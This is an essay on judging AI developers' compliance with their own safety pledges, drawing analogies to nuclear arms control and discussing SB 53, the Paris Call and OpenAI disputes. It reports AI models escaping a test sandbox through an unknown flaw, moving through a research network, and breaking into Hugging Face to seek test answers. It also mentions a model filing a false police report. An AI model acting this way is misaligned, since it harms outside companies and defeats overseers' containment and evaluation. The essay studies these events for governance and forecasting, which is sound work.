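Most AI developers' safety frameworks contain few commitments that a company could violate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic's framework highest at 34% and Cohere's lowest at 8%. A low score is not a violation, and a company that promises less has fewer promises to break. A simple count of violations could therefore make Cohere look more reliable than Anthropic. Similarly, the INF Treaty had many rules and produced more recorded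 breaches than the Biological Weapons Convention.

California turned these pledges into legal duties with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. Developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million must publish a framework (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). They must follow it, but they choose what it contains. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws on frameworks and incident reporting in New York and Illinois.

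The weak point of California's SB 53 is verification. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on the press, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. Ziosi and colleagues are more hopeful in *Trust but Verify* (2026). They describe a bargain in which companies design their own precautions and government bodies check their claims, but they say California still has to strengthen its means of evaluation. In 2026 the accusation that OpenAI had broken the law came from a private watchdog group, much as ARI had expected.

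International declarations are even vaguer. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which governments and companies signed on 9 November 2026, has no deadlines. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, notes that it also has no shared risk limits and that Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. The list of signatories is uncertain, since Stanciuc counted six countries and ten companies, while Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine of each.

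In the Paris Call, developers promise to support independent testing of their models "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". A company that never admitted an outside tester could say it had not thought testing appropriate. The promise to build mechanisms for shutting models down is firmer, since a company either has them or does not, but the call sets no deadline and gives nobody the right to inspect. In five years, an analyst may find no violations and still not know which developers took the call seriously.

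A pledge with a deadline is much easier to judge than one without. In October 2025 OpenAI signed an agreement with California's attorney general that gave the foundation controlling the company a year to appoint another director who did not also sit on the company's board. The foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on 9 September 2026. *OpenAI Report Card*, a page by critics who call the move a bare minimum, records that OpenAI met the requirement about six weeks early. The requirement was easy to meet, so meeting it is weak evidence of OpenAI's intentions, but nobody disputes what happened.

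### Three disputes over OpenAI's pledges

The three disputes from 2026 that follow all concern OpenAI. This may reflect closer scrutiny more than greater carelessness, because OpenAI publishes detailed rules and the Midas Project, a watchdog group, compares its conduct with them. Other companies have had incidents too. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as defendants alongside OpenAI, and the incidents it lists include a false report that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police. The IAEA's list of eight violators had a similar bias, since it depended on who confessed and who was being watched.

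The first accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, days after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI rated its hacking risk "High", one level below Critical. The Midas Project said that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework therefore required special safeguards against deception and sabotage by the model, and that OpenAI had released it without them. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods. OpenAI believed this model could not, but admitted that it had no definitive test and relied on substitutes.

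Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous. The Midas Project added that if it was, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. They have a point, because OpenAI explained its reading in the safety report released with the model, just when the rule began to constrain it. But it did so in public, and outsiders could make the accusation only because OpenAI had published the High rating. A developer that meant to keep its central promise might well have done the same with a badly drafted rule, so the episode is only slight evidence against OpenAI.

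In September the Midas Project made a different complaint. OpenAI had published a second document that May, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to satisfy SB 53 and European rules. The document names four categories of risk, including loss of control (when people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down), and defines three tiers for each category except harmful manipulation. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no tiers in the safety reports for OpenAI's next three major releases, in June, July and September. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach.

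The wording of the newer framework gives OpenAI a partial defense. It commits the company to use tiers "where appropriate and practicable", describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory, and does not explicitly promise to publish a tier for every model. But it says OpenAI will publish details of its risk assessments when a model launches, and it lists loss of control among the risks the company currently estimates. According to the Midas Project, the older framework has no loss-of-control category, so assessments under it would not cover that risk.

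Publishing a number from one to three takes almost no effort, and a capable organisation that fails at an easy duty invites suspicion. But OpenAI might have found the number awkward to publish. A model belongs in the second tier for loss of control if, among other things, it can reliably evade monitoring, and OpenAI would have had to publish its rating in the months after its models had escaped from a test. The tiers would also be missing if an office had simply kept using its old template. The three omissions may well share one cause, in which case they count as only one warning.

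### The Hugging Face incident

The escape is the most serious of the three cases, and the hardest in which to find a broken promise. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking other systems and confined them to a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that linked the sandbox to the outside, and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, because they had reasoned that it might hold the answers to the test.

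Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test. OpenAI had kept the promise in its May framework to run models in sandboxes with restricted outside access, but it had not promised that the sandboxes would contain them. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the incident, because the law covers only incidents that injure people or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes evaluations of this kind. As in Iraq in 1990, compliance with formal duties did not rule out serious danger.

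Critics argue that OpenAI still broke its central promise. One of the models was an unreleased system more capable than anything OpenAI had on sale. If it reached the framework's Critical level, OpenAI should have had much stronger safeguards around it before continuing. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that "a plain reading" of the framework put the model at that level. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's questions on this point. In August, OpenAI described a later model, Astra, as the first it was designating Critical.

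The definition leaves room for both views. One successful attack does not show that a model can break into "many" critical systems, and people can argue about whether Hugging Face was a hardened target. But the models did plan and carry out an attack from start to finish without human direction. OpenAI writes in its May framework that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. It is hard to see how it could have ruled out the Critical level for a model that had just done this. The stronger complaint is therefore about what OpenAI did after it learned of the attack, because it may have underestimated the model in good faith before the test.

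OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July is weak evidence of good faith, because Hugging Face had published an account of the intrusion five days earlier and investigators might have traced it to OpenAI. OpenAI's later sacrifices are more informative. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and that its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold. Its new monitoring added roughly a fifth to the computing power used by the work it covered. After concluding on 6 August that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI also paused work on the model wherever that work did not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that the Preparedness Framework required this slowdown.

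In one summer, OpenAI apparently neglected an easy duty but fulfilled a harder one by pausing. An analyst who treated the missing tiers as a sign of general contempt for the framework would have predicted no pause. The pause is not conclusive evidence of commitment to the framework, since OpenAI was under intense public scrutiny at the time and released Astra in early September. A pause is also easy to reverse, like North Korea's freeze at Yongbyon. But inspectors monitored that freeze, whereas the public has mainly OpenAI's word for this pause.

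### Rewriting a promise instead of breaking it

An AI developer can escape a limit in its own framework by editing the framework, while a state that wants to escape a treaty limit must cheat, withdraw or persuade the other parties to change the text. Johnston described SB 53 as asking companies only to adopt a plan of their choice and be honest about it, "changing it as needed". A company that loosens a rule the day before releasing a model may not have violated anything.

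When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The nearest equivalent in arms control is the clause that lets a state leave the NPT if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. Both clauses let a party give up a promise without breaking its terms if circumstances change, and leave that party to judge whether they have.

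The NPT requires three months' notice of withdrawal, which gave the United States time in 1993 to talk North Korea into suspending its withdrawal. But OpenAI promises in its May framework to explain important changes in a public log within 30 days after making them, and by then it could already have released a model under the new rule.

A country also usually leaves a treaty in a single visible act, while a company can loosen its framework one clause at a time. If several developers adopt clauses like OpenAI's, each can lower its standards because another has done so, and the industry can abandon a safeguard without anyone breaking a pledge. Something like this may have started. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development as they approached certain red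 lines, according to KQED.

A company can revise its safety framework without weakening it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework again, and the changes it had announced by then mostly added safeguards. A framework from 2023 would need new rules by 2026 even if the company had the best intentions. Iran's change to its reporting deadline in 2007, which gave it an excuse for hiding the Fordow plant, suggests that the most worrying revision would remove a requirement the company was about to have to meet. Leaving a treaty to build a banned weapon counts as a major defection even when it is lawful, so analysts should also count such a revision as a major defection if it removes the framework's central promise.

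### How far the comparison holds

Published comparisons between nuclear arms control and AI have dealt more with inspection than with intent. An early example, Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), concludes that, with enough preparation, verifying an AI treaty would not have to be harder than the problems nuclear inspectors have managed. The preparation would include ways to check computer chips without exposing secrets, and a partial inspection system that governments could expand quickly once they were willing. This is plausible for a treaty between states, but it helps less in judging a company's voluntary pledge, because there are no inspectors yet and the company has not agreed to admit any.

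The most important difference between arms control and AI developers' pledges is that the pledges have no inspectors. The IAEA detected North Korea's undeclared plutonium because it had the right to take wipe samples from glove boxes. Outsiders had to ask OpenAI whether its July model was Critical. In a letter to the company, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked specific questions, set a deadline of 24 September for answers, and called for mandatory independent audits. A precise request with a deadline is the right approach, but a refusal from OpenAI would have been less informative than North Korea's refusal to the IAEA, because a company has ordinary commercial and legal reasons to say little.

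A lapse means something different when there are many competitors. The United States and the Soviet Union mostly watched each other, whereas a leading AI developer has several rivals at home and others in China. When four developers weaken similar promises, a common pressure is a likelier explanation than that each one happens to be untrustworthy. Kaplow found that governments comply less with the NPT when they see others cheating, which suggests that developers would do the same. Persuading one company to restore its pledge may therefore achieve little unless its rivals restore theirs too.

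AI developers also move much faster. A large Soviet radar took five to seven years to build, while about a month passed between OpenAI's first warning about Astra and the model's release. A company's leadership can change even faster, as when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and reinstated him within days. A compliance record from two years ago may therefore describe a company with different leaders and much weaker models.

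An AI system that does damage may be acting against its developer's wishes, a difficulty that has only a faint parallel in the nuclear cases. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had broken into Hugging Face in this way, people would probably call it "a dangerous act of cyber-espionage". They would also infer that the state was hostile. OpenAI had told its models to hack, but not to leave the sandbox or attack another company. The closest nuclear case is South Korea, whose government said it had not known what its scientists were doing. A forecaster has to judge a company's intentions separately from its ability to control what it builds, because a company with excellent intentions may still lack that control.

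California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, rejects this separation. On 16 November 2026 he sued OpenAI for public nuisance and unfair competition. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) quotes his claim that the Hugging Face hack was "the predictable result of an internal culture" that put growth ahead of safety, and one of 80 known incidents. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the suit singles out one company for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified.

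Bonta argues from character, while Pusateri argues from base rates. If careful developers have such incidents as often as careless ones, 80 of them are not evidence about OpenAI in particular. Nobody outside the companies can tell who is right, because the number of incidents means little without the number of tests. As a hypothetical example, 80 escapes in a million test runs would be a tenth the rate of 8 escapes in 10,000.

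The argument about likelihood ratios applies to AI developers' pledges with little change. So does the advice to look at what a violator gives up and to ask what else would have to be true if a lapse were part of something larger. Treaty analysts' emphasis on the breach itself does not transfer, since for AI developers, incidents that break no rule and changes to the rules themselves may be more important evidence.

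### What outsiders would need to record now

Forecasters of nuclear defection still lack a dated list of every NPT member's small breaches, including those of members that never defected. Researchers could start a similar list of AI developers' small breaches of their pledges while the events are recent.

| What to record | Why it would help |
|---|---|
| A dated copy of every framework and each change to it | Shows whether a company loosened a rule just before the rule applied |
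| Each duty that a new model triggers, and when the company performed it | Shows how often developers that keep their main promises miss small ones |
| Every escape or unauthorised action, with the number of tests run | Allows fair comparison between companies |
| Who found each lapse, and whether the company expected exposure | Separates a free confession from a forced one |
| Specific requests for access or documents, and the replies | Makes a refusal easier to interpret |
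| Who led the company at the time | Prevents analysts from blaming new leaders for an old record |
| What would count as a major defection, written down beforehand | Stops analysts from redefining the outcome later |

Outsiders can already collect the published frameworks and the dates of safety reports, but the companies would have to supply the incidents and test numbers. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures. A voluntary system would penalise them for this by making their silent competitors look safer. A legal duty to report would fix this if it covered internal tests and harmless escapes. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that OpenAI asked California in August 2026 to require monitoring for serious incidents during training and evaluation, a year after lobbying against SB 53. One industry executive thought such rules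 might also burden OpenAI's smaller competitors, but the rules would produce useful data whatever OpenAI's motive.

Even complete records would support only rough forecasts for some time. If one of the 12 developers in the 2025 study went on to abandon its central promise, the rate would be about 8%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.2% to 38%. Counting each model release separately would add cases, but one company's releases share managers and habits, so ten of them would provide much less evidence than ten independent observations.
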